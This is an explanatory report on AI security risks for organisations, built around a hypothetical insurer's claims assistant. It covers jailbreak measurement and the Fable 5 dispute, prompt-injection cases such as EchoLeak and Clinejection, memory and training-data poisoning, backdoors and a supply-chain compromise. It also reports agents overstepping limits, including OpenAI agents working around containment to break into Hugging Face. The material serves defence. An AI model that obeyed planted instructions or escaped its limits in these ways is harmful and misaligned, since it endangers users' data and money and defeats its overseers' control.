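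OpenAI uses similar reasoning about biological weapons. It worries less about one answer getting past one layer of protection, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It also thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, so it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two less serious kinds. A minor jailbreak gets a model to do something its safeguards block only as a precaution, while a narrow one unlocks only a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it.

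On this scale, the same behaviour can receive different scores at different times. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero now that every security scanner detects it. This is sensible, but the score then depends on a judgement about what attackers could do without the jailbreak, and the provider whose safeguards failed has an interest in that judgement.

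### How long experts need

The time experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. Davies gave the times as ten minutes and seven hours.

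In May 2026, The Star reported that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The two figures come from different subjects and models, so they do not show that progress has stalled. AISI had still found major gaps in every leading model it had tested.

The longest times apply only to the subjects that providers have worked hardest to protect. Davies reported five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a buyer should ask which subjects a supplier's figure covers. Davies also reported differences between providers, from roughly 30 minutes to five hours for their latest models. General ability was a poor guide to resistance, as it was in the Gray Swan competition on prompt injection. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation.

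These hours were also recorded under unusual conditions. OpenAI has given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and access to the written reasoning of its safety monitors. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same weakness. But AISI has few testers, while a popular product has millions of users, and only one of them has to find and publish a method.

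Automation may make hours of expert work a less useful measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. Government testers used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

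Defences have improved since then. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts concerning high-risk biology, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3%. The gap exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI had the attempts written to defeat earlier models. But half of them came from an attacker program that was not used in Astra's training. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, though OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws. OpenAI has since added protections against these.

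### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and its critics disagreed publicly about what counts as a jailbreak. On 9 June, the company released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to vetted partners. Fable 5 had the same weights but came with classifiers, separate programs that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier detected such a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. In its *System Card* (2026) for both forms, Anthropic concluded that the cyber safeguards were extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

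Within days, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but that its classifiers worked separately from those refusals. Anthropic added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

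Part of this disagreement was about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the word for attacks that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Most researchers would also count getting past the model's own refusals. By 30 June Anthropic was also using the word more broadly, and described the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor.

A report by Amazon researchers had greater consequences. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

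Anthropic responded that the method had given attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's comparison is a good argument that the harm was small, but the safeguards had still let through something they were set to block.

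0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reported that eleven jailbreak techniques from the company's catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN sells protection against such attacks, and a count does not show how serious the jailbreaks were. A news report on the government's options, quoted by Willison, acknowledged that perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible. If so, a regulator or buyer who demands perfect resistance will have to reject every model or accept a promise that no supplier can keep.

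The suspension also affected customers who had done nothing wrong. An insurer that had moved its claims assistant to Fable 5 at launch would have lost the model for 19 days because of someone else's jailbreak. Its continuity plan would have needed to include a second, already tested model.

### What an automated study measured

Franco's study measured how often an automated attacker could obtain harmful answers to 7,826 requests on subjects from fraud to child safety. Five models from different companies reviewed the answers that an initial check had flagged, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five models rated the answer harmful. The study did not examine Pliny's or Amazon's methods.

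Franco used two methods on all the models, including Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. In the persuasion method, the attacker reworded each request once and did not see the reply. In the search method, the attacker tried several rewordings and used the replies to develop the most promising ones. The success rates below are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, counting each request as one attack per method.

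| Model | Attacks that received any reply | Success of persuasion | Success of search | Success of both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 3.00% | 8.52% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 56.1% | 0.42% | 5.02% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 76.4% | 7.63% | 8.75% | 8.19% |

These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Users could get harmful answers from Fable 5, and many successful searches needed only one or two steps. But only 0.28% of attacks on cybersecurity subjects succeeded, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded most often on misinformation (21.7%), which its new classifiers did not cover. This fits Anthropic's account of where its protection was strongest, though the study did not separate the classifiers' effect from that of the model's training. Franco notes that the filters and monitoring around a finished product would reduce the rates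 further.

Search succeeded less often against Fable 5 largely because the model did not reply to some attacks. Among attacks that received a reply, search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An unanswered attack does no harm, but a model that often fails to reply may frustrate honest users.

The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst overall. Franco used a different attacker model against it, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also suggests a decline, reporting somewhat more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than from other recent Claude models. An organisation that has approved one version of a model should therefore test the next one before switching.

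The rates also depend heavily on the judges. For Fable 5, the combined rate would be 4.45% if one judge's vote were enough and 0.82% if all five had to agree. The study's first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used three judges, one of which approved nearly everything. In a sample of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 that Franco read, about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, so an auditor who read only the first line would record them as safe. Most of these answers went on to supply what the attacker wanted.

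### Telling a jailbreak from a prompt injection

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak by its aim and a direct prompt injection by its method, so one attack can be both. The taxonomy's index lists the entire group under "prompt injection", while OpenAI reports jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections separately. A supplier's figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include or exclude jailbreaks.

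An incident log usually needs to record only who supplied the text and whose limit the model broke. An incident is a jailbreak if a user's text gets past the provider's safeguards, and a direct injection if the user's text overrides the insurer's instructions. If the text came from an outsider, the incident is an indirect injection, whichever limit the model broke.

Suppose a handler persuades the claims assistant to reveal its system prompt. This is a direct prompt injection, because the instruction to keep the prompt secret came from the insurer, though many people would call it a jailbreak. Reporting it to the provider may achieve little. Anthropic, for example, does not try to prevent users from extracting system prompts, and publishes its own. The insurer should assume that users can read the prompt, so it should keep passwords and confidential rules out of it.

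A garage might instead send an estimate with hidden text that gets past the model's safety training and makes the assistant draft a threatening letter to the customer. The hidden text works like a jailbreak, but the handler who opened the estimate is not the attacker. Suspending the handler's account would punish a victim and leave the document in the file. The insurer needs to isolate the estimate, look for the same text in other claims and check what else the assistant did after reading it. It should also tell the provider, because the model failed to refuse.

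The hardest jailbreak to recognise is one set up before the insurer buys the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker who plants material in training data can make a chosen word or phrase act as a universal jailbreak. In the chat log it looks like any other jailbreak, because a user types the phrase and the model stops refusing. But the user may have typed it by accident, and blocking that user would leave the trigger in place for everyone else. The insurer should take the model out of service and ask the supplier where the training data came from and which other versions were trained on it.

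## Agents: how permissions and memory decide the damage

Suppose a claimant's email contains a hidden instruction to find another customer's medical report and send it to an outsider. If a handler pastes that email into an ordinary chatbot and the model obeys, the handler just gets a strange reply, because the chatbot has no access to medical reports and no way to send one. The claims assistant can search customer files and open web pages, so the same instruction could cause a data breach.

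The insurer's own developers decide which actions the model's output can trigger, so the insurer has far more control over what a successful injection can do than over whether one succeeds. Its influence over success is limited because that depends mostly on the model's training and the attacker's skill.

### Too many functions, too many permissions, too little approval

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets an application take damaging actions when its model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. The definition applies whether the cause is an attack, a badly worded request from an honest user or a plain mistake.

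OWASP traces the weakness to three sources. An agent has too many functions if its tools can do things its job does not require. It has too many permissions if the accounts those tools use have more access than the job requires. It has too much autonomy if it can take high-impact actions without a person's approval.

In OWASP's example, an assistant summarises a user's incoming email, but its developers chose a mail tool that can also send messages. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developers could have prevented this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, using a login that only permits reading, or making the user press "send" on every message.

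A tool can have limited functions but overly broad permissions. The claims assistant's file search may only be able to read files but still use an account that can open every customer's file. OWASP recommends that a tool act with the rights of the user it is serving. That works when a handler asks a question in the chat window, but not when an email arrives overnight and no handler is logged in. The insurer's developers would have to build a substitute, such as a temporary login that opens only the file for the claim being processed.

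A flaw in an agent can be more serious when the agent acts without approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the security company Manifold found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw "high" by default and "critical" for users who had switched on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking.

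### The agent that sorted Cline's problem reports

Cline is an AI programming tool with millions of installations. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands on the computer that processed the reports. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how instructions in a report's title could make the agent install and run an outsider's code. Khan, a security researcher, tested this on his own copy of the project, and every attempt worked.

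The agent's official permissions let it read Cline's code but not change it. However, it shared temporary storage with the nightly process that published new versions of Cline, and that process held the publishing credentials. If an attacker got the agent to plant files in that storage, the attacker could copy the credentials after the nightly process loaded the files.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and got no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline's staff then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong credential while replacing the exposed ones, according to the company's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). On 17 February someone used the credential that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available, according to LWN's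 *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

The harm was small. The altered version installed a second, legitimate program without the user's consent, and Cline reports that nobody took user data. Khan considers the agent the intruder's most obvious way in, but this is not certain. Even so, the agent did not need the power to run commands in order to read and label reports. Rizwan writes that granting that power in this setting amounted to granting it to every GitHub user.

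### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world.

The claims assistant has all three, because it can search customer files, read emails from strangers, and open web pages. Opening a page can send data out, since the site's owner can see the address requested and the model can write a customer's diagnosis into that address. A planted sentence could therefore make the assistant look up the diagnosis and send it to the attacker by opening a page on the attacker's site.

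The insurer can block this theft by removing any one of the three:

- **Private data.** If the assistant can open only the sender's own file, the search for another customer's report fails. The attacker might still obtain the insurer's private notes on the sender, such as a suspicion of fraud.
- **Untrusted content.** If the assistant reads only text written by the insurer's staff, the attacker has no way to deliver the instruction.
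- **A way out.** If the assistant cannot send anything outside the insurer, it may still find the report and even copy it into a draft, but the report goes no further unless a handler sends the draft.

Ordinary software has to enforce these restrictions, because an injection may override a line in the system prompt.

Blocking untrusted content would defeat the purpose of an assistant that reads claims. Closing every route by which data could leave is more realistic but hard to verify. Willison points out that an automatically loaded image or a link the user clicks can carry data out, just as an email can. The reference line on a bank payment might also carry data out.

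Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated this kind of theft since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The suppliers fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the stolen data took out. Nobody blocks that route for a customer who combines tools from different suppliers. An email tool and a web tool may each pass a security review and still complete the trifecta when the insurer connects both to one agent, so the insurer has to review the combination.

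### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chat messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives the researchers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

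Copilot had to retrieve the email before the attack could begin. The researchers wrote a long message with sections on common workplace subjects, such as staff leave, and repeated their instructions in each one. A question on any of these subjects could bring part of the email into Copilot's context. Microsoft had a filter for detecting injections, but it let the email through. The researchers had worded the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system.

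When an employee later asked a question, the model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its software missed links written in a less common format. The address was presented as an image's, so the employee's browser tried to load it without a click.

The last remaining defence was that the browser would load images only from approved addresses, which did not include the attacker's site. But the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from other sites on request. The researchers sent the image request through this service, which passed it to the attacker's server along with the stolen information. The email also told the model not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

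Security writers call this a "zero-click" attack, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that Copilot could not send emails by itself. A reviewer who looked only at Copilot's list of tools might have concluded that it had no way to send data out.

The researchers showed that the attack worked against the real product, but there is no evidence that a criminal used it. They reported it privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and both disclosed it publicly in June. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. The flaw still received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first injection "weaponized" to steal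 data from a product in use, which could suggest a real theft, but they conclude that private disclosure prevented harm.

Ravia knew of no setting that would have let a customer's administrators prevent the attack. Microsoft has since reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot, which removes the untrusted content but makes answers less complete. An insurer buying such a product should ask whether it has this setting and whether the setting is on by default.

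### Meta's Rule of Two

Blocking every route by which data could leave would not stop the $480 invoice for worn brakes, because that attack steals money and needs no private data. Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that his trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomed a broader rule from Meta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session (a stretch of work with a single context): it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a dependable way to detect and refuse injections.

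The claims assistant breaks this rule whenever it pays a small claim on its own. The simplest remedy is to have a handler approve every payment, but the insurer would lose much of the time it hoped to save. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. The assistant could look up a garage's prices on the web, then permanently lose web access before it opens the customer's file, though it would still need approval for the payment.

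Meta accepts an agent that reads untrusted text and takes actions, provided it has no access to anything sensitive. This combination can still do harm, as Willison soon noted in a correction to his post. The risk depends largely on what an organisation considers sensitive. A payment system obviously qualifies, but an organisation may overlook the calendar in which an assistant books repairs, even though a sentence planted in text the assistant reads could make it cancel a week of appointments.

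An agent can do harm through what it tells people, even if it takes no action. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a transfer of €0.02 with instructions in its description field. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, those instructions could make the assistant deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

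Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's reply, which it counts among the less serious results of injection. That ranking may be wrong for the insurer, because if a hidden footnote keeps a lawyer's deadline out of a summary, missing the deadline could cost far more than a $499 payment.

The rule also relies heavily on people reading what they approve. Meta mentions that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and a handler who sees 200 payment requests a day could easily do the same. Suppliers are also changing how often their products ask for approval. In his 2026 posts on the trifecta, Willison notes that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code now defaults to "auto mode" on several paid plans, which means the user no longer approves each step. A risk owner who relies on approval should check after each update that it is still switched on.

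### Poisoned memory

An ordinary injection loses its effect when the session ends. But many agents save notes about users' preferences, suppliers or past tasks and add them to the model's input in later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information into those notes.

ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how the security company Forcepoint demonstrated an attack on a travel assistant that remembers booking advice. The attacker sets up a web page that looks like an official travel notice and contains hidden text. The assistant receives the hidden text with the rest of the page and saves the attacker's false information as a trusted fact. When a user later asks for travel advice, the assistant recommends a fake booking company.

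At the insurer, an attacker posing as a garage could write in March that the garage has changed its bank account. The assistant saves the new number. In June an honest customer submits a genuine repair bill from that garage, and the assistant pays the attacker. Someone who investigates the payment will find only a note that the insurer's own assistant wrote.

This also weakens the Rule of Two, which counts properties within a session. The assistant could read the March email in a session where it has no power to pay, then make the payment in a session where it reads only trusted notes. Both sessions would appear to comply. The insurer can close this gap by recording the source of every saved note and trusting the note no more than that source.

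Forcepoint recommends giving each new memory a risk score, then rejecting or isolating those that score highly, or asking the user about them. This should catch crude attempts, but a change of bank details is harder to judge because the false message may look exactly like a real one. The insurer would be safer keeping bank details in a database that the model can read but not alter, and having an employee ring the garage on a known number before changing them. Memory poisoning does not alter the model's weights, so the insurer can undo it by deleting the false note and any others based on it, provided that it can find them.

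### When one agent misleads another

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, and text from an outsider can travel with it. A cryptocurrency transfer on 4 May 2026 shows how. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. Bankrbot, a separate agent, carries out cryptocurrency transactions when users write to it on X. It creates a wallet for each account that deals with it, including Grok's.

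According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), the attacker found or placed a membership token in Grok's wallet that reportedly widened its transfer rights. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply, which contained a plain English payment request to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated this as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker three billion tokens, worth between $155,000 and $200,000. The original post has disappeared, so this sequence rests on other users' accounts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives a similar version, also marked as reported.

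Bankrbot's developer said that 80% of the money had come back and that talks would settle what happened to the rest. The recovery depended on persuading the recipient to return the money, because nobody can simply cancel such a transfer.

Grok may have done only what the user asked, which was to translate a message. The serious mistake was designing Bankrbot to treat a sentence in a public reply as permission to spend. An earlier version had ignored everything Grok wrote, to prevent this sort of chain, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the software. Bankr has since restored and strengthened it. A list of permitted recipients or a spending limit, checked by ordinary software, would also have prevented or reduced the loss.

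The insurer would run the same risk if it added a second agent that pays whatever the claims assistant recommends. Text from a stranger's email would then reach the payment agent in a message from the claims assistant, which it trusts. The payment agent should therefore check the policy and the customer's record itself, and treat the recommendation as untrusted whenever it draws on an outside document.

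### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Cyera, a security company that sells protection for company data, has collected 188 such cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The count does not show how common these failures are, because we don't know how many agents were in use. In October 2026, Mother Jones reported in *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* that large US banks had found customers' AI agents working inside accounts without the banks' approval, sometimes outside the customers' own instructions. One senior bank official said that banks struggle to tell an authorised agent from one that has gone rogue. Many banks now give certain AI tools read-only access to account data.

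Read-only access works here because it does not depend on the reason for a bad transaction. Other controls are more specialised.

| Control | Effect on an attack | Effect on an agent's own error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer functions and narrower permissions | Puts some actions out of the attacker's reach | Puts the same actions out of the agent's reach |
| Human approval of important actions | Helps, unless the attacker also misleads the reviewer | Helps, if the reviewer checks the facts |
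| Spending limits and caps on actions per hour | Reduce the loss | Reduce the loss |
| Screening incoming text for injections | Stops some attacks | None |
| Reading only trusted text | Removes the attacker's way in | Little |
| Clearer instructions and tests on ordinary claims | Little | Makes errors rarer |

An organisation can satisfy Meta's Rule of Two and still have a dangerous agent. Meta gives the example of a programming agent that reads only trusted material and can change a company's live systems without asking anyone. An outsider would find it hard to inject instructions, but a mistake by the agent could bring those systems down. Meta notes that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive permissions.

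Restrictions also have to hold when an agent looks for ways around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack it, but they worked around the limits meant to contain them to complete their assigned tasks. A limit that is only an instruction to the model would be of little use against an agent that does this.

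After a wrong payment, the insurer needs to know whether someone planted an instruction or the assistant mishandled an ordinary claim. It cannot tell from the payment record, because in both cases the login was valid and the sum was below the limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. An investigator needs the full context that the model received before it requested the payment. If that context contains a planted sentence, the investigator has to search for copies, including in the assistant's saved notes. If it does not, the insurer has to find out which ordinary claims the assistant gets wrong and reopen those it has already paid.

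## Poisoned data, backdoored models and compromised suppliers

A wrong payment may be the result of an attack even if an investigator finds no planted sentence behind it, because someone may have changed how the model behaves before the insurer installed it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from. In model poisoning, an attacker who controls the model alters its weights, for instance by training it further, and passes on the altered copy.

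### What a poisoner may want

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compares models trained on partly corrupted text with otherwise identical models trained on clean text. The more text was corrupted, the worse the models became at predicting clean text. The study used larger shares of corrupted text than backdoor studies do. An outsider would struggle to corrupt that much of the web, and a developer would probably notice the damage to the model.

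Wrong answers on one subject are easier to miss. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short texts favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, and models trained on them leaned towards the favoured company. A garage chain could try the same with comments praising its repairs, and a tester would notice only by asking about garages. Safety filters also learn from data, so they can be poisoned too. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that poisoning 1% of a filter's training data could make it flag 98% of harmless questions about professional law.

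A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the claims assistant might approve any claim whose damage description contains a particular phrase, and handle all other claims normally.

### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

If the insurer tests a new model on 5,000 past claims and none of them contains the trigger, a backdoored model will do as well as a clean one. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models they had poisoned. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability, compared with 58.3% for the matching clean model.

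Guessing the trigger is impractical without some clue. A program that tried a million combinations a second would need about 32 years to test every possible trigger of just three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

Safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic tried a range of safety-training methods on backdoored models, and the hidden behaviour survived.

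### The study that needed only 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data to poison a model. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They gave each size about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

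Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a string of random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers compared the perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, of output generated with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the output was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

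The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard training set, but only 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's. The table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had depended on keeping the share at 0.0035%.

| Model size | Training text | Documents needed at a constant share | Documents needed at a constant number |
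|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | About 5,400 | 250 |
| 520 billion weights | 11 trillion tokens | About 229,000 | 250, if the finding holds at this size |

The last row uses the estimate of training text that Vassilev and colleagues cite, and goes far beyond anything the study tested. If poisoning takes a constant number of documents, collecting more text gives the attacker more places to plant them but doesn't require the attacker to plant more. If it took a constant share, collecting more text would make poisoning harder. A constant number also means that filters have to catch nearly all the documents in a large attack. If an attacker plants 2,500, a filter has to remove 96% of them to get down to the 100 that failed.

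Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained finished models further. They taught a model from Meta's Llama family to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. A large archive of genuine claims might therefore offer little protection against a small set of poisoned ones.

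### How far the result reaches

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when triggered is a nuisance, but it is of little use to a fraudster. The study also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

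Hu and colleagues studied both questions in October 2026. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. They gave each agent 32 tries at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

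With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was a kind of text that would occur naturally on the target's computers, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant. Both rates rose with model size.

But 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500 in a single run with the rare trigger, the command appeared for 1.4% of requests. So the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every kind of backdoor. A harmful one that survives later training may take many more, and neither study covers models as large as the leading commercial ones.

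The attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing this through comments on public web pages, using simulated comments to avoid disturbing real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Of the simulated comments they added to those pages, 71.9% remained after the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the developers' filters. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page.

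At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to poison 250. Most pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,000 comments, which automated posting could easily handle. But nobody has shown that 250 short comments would be enough. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens.

The two follow-up studies also found opposite effects of model size. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models during later training. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, and under 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better. The difference may be because Graf's team planted a general preference and Hu's team a specific rule, but it is too early to tell a buyer whether planted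 behavior is more or less likely to persist in a bigger model.

### Exposure for organisations that train nothing

Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from a backdoor in the weights. An insurer that downloads a model risks both. A malware scanner may find the code but will not find the backdoor, because the weights are numbers and contain no program to recognise. Renting access to a model over the internet keeps its files off the insurer's computers, but a backdoor would work just as well, and the insurer could not examine the weights.

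Many companies also pay a supplier to fine-tune a model, which means adapting it to their work by training it on their own records. At the insurer, the records would be past claims, and claimants wrote much of the text in them. Without breaking into any system, a fraud ring could put the same unusual phrase into many small, valid claims. If the insurer later used those claims for fine-tuning, the model might learn to associate the phrase with approval.

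The documents that an application retrieves are an easier target. Suppose someone adds a fake bulletin to the insurer's shared guidance folder, stating that every policy covers flood damage to parked cars. When a handler asks about floods, the search returns the bulletin and the assistant repeats it. One document can be enough, because it only has to rank highly for the question the attacker has in mind. It doesn't need a hidden command, so a filter that looks for indirect injections would let it through.

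The insurer can delete the false document, as with poisoned agent memory, but it also has to find the replies that relied on it. It can make the attack harder by keeping official guidance in a collection that only named staff can edit. If each answer shows its source, a handler may notice a bulletin that nobody in the department wrote.

Finally, every application runs on software packages written by outsiders, and an attacker who gets into one of those can ignore the model altogether.

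### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free package that lets an application send requests to many companies' models through one interface. Developers usually get it from PyPI, the public library of packages for the programming language Python. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

The attackers had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's automated process always installed the newest version of Trivy without verifying it. The malicious scanner stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the attackers then bypassed the normal release process and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly. These versions searched the computers they ran on for passwords and access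 keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI's staff blocked the files. LiteLLM said the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but told anyone who had installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check whether they were affected. There may be fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems may fetch the same package many times a day. Still, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

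The malware in this attack was ordinary code that did not change what any model had learned. It would have stolen the same passwords from inside a package for drawing charts. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Cory Michal, security chief at the company AppOmni, likewise calls it a software supply-chain compromise rather than abuse of a model's behaviour. An affected insurer therefore had to change every password and key on the computers involved, and replacing or retraining the model would not have helped. The attack still matters to companies that use AI because a package like LiteLLM often runs on computers that hold the keys to several model suppliers and to the company's databases.

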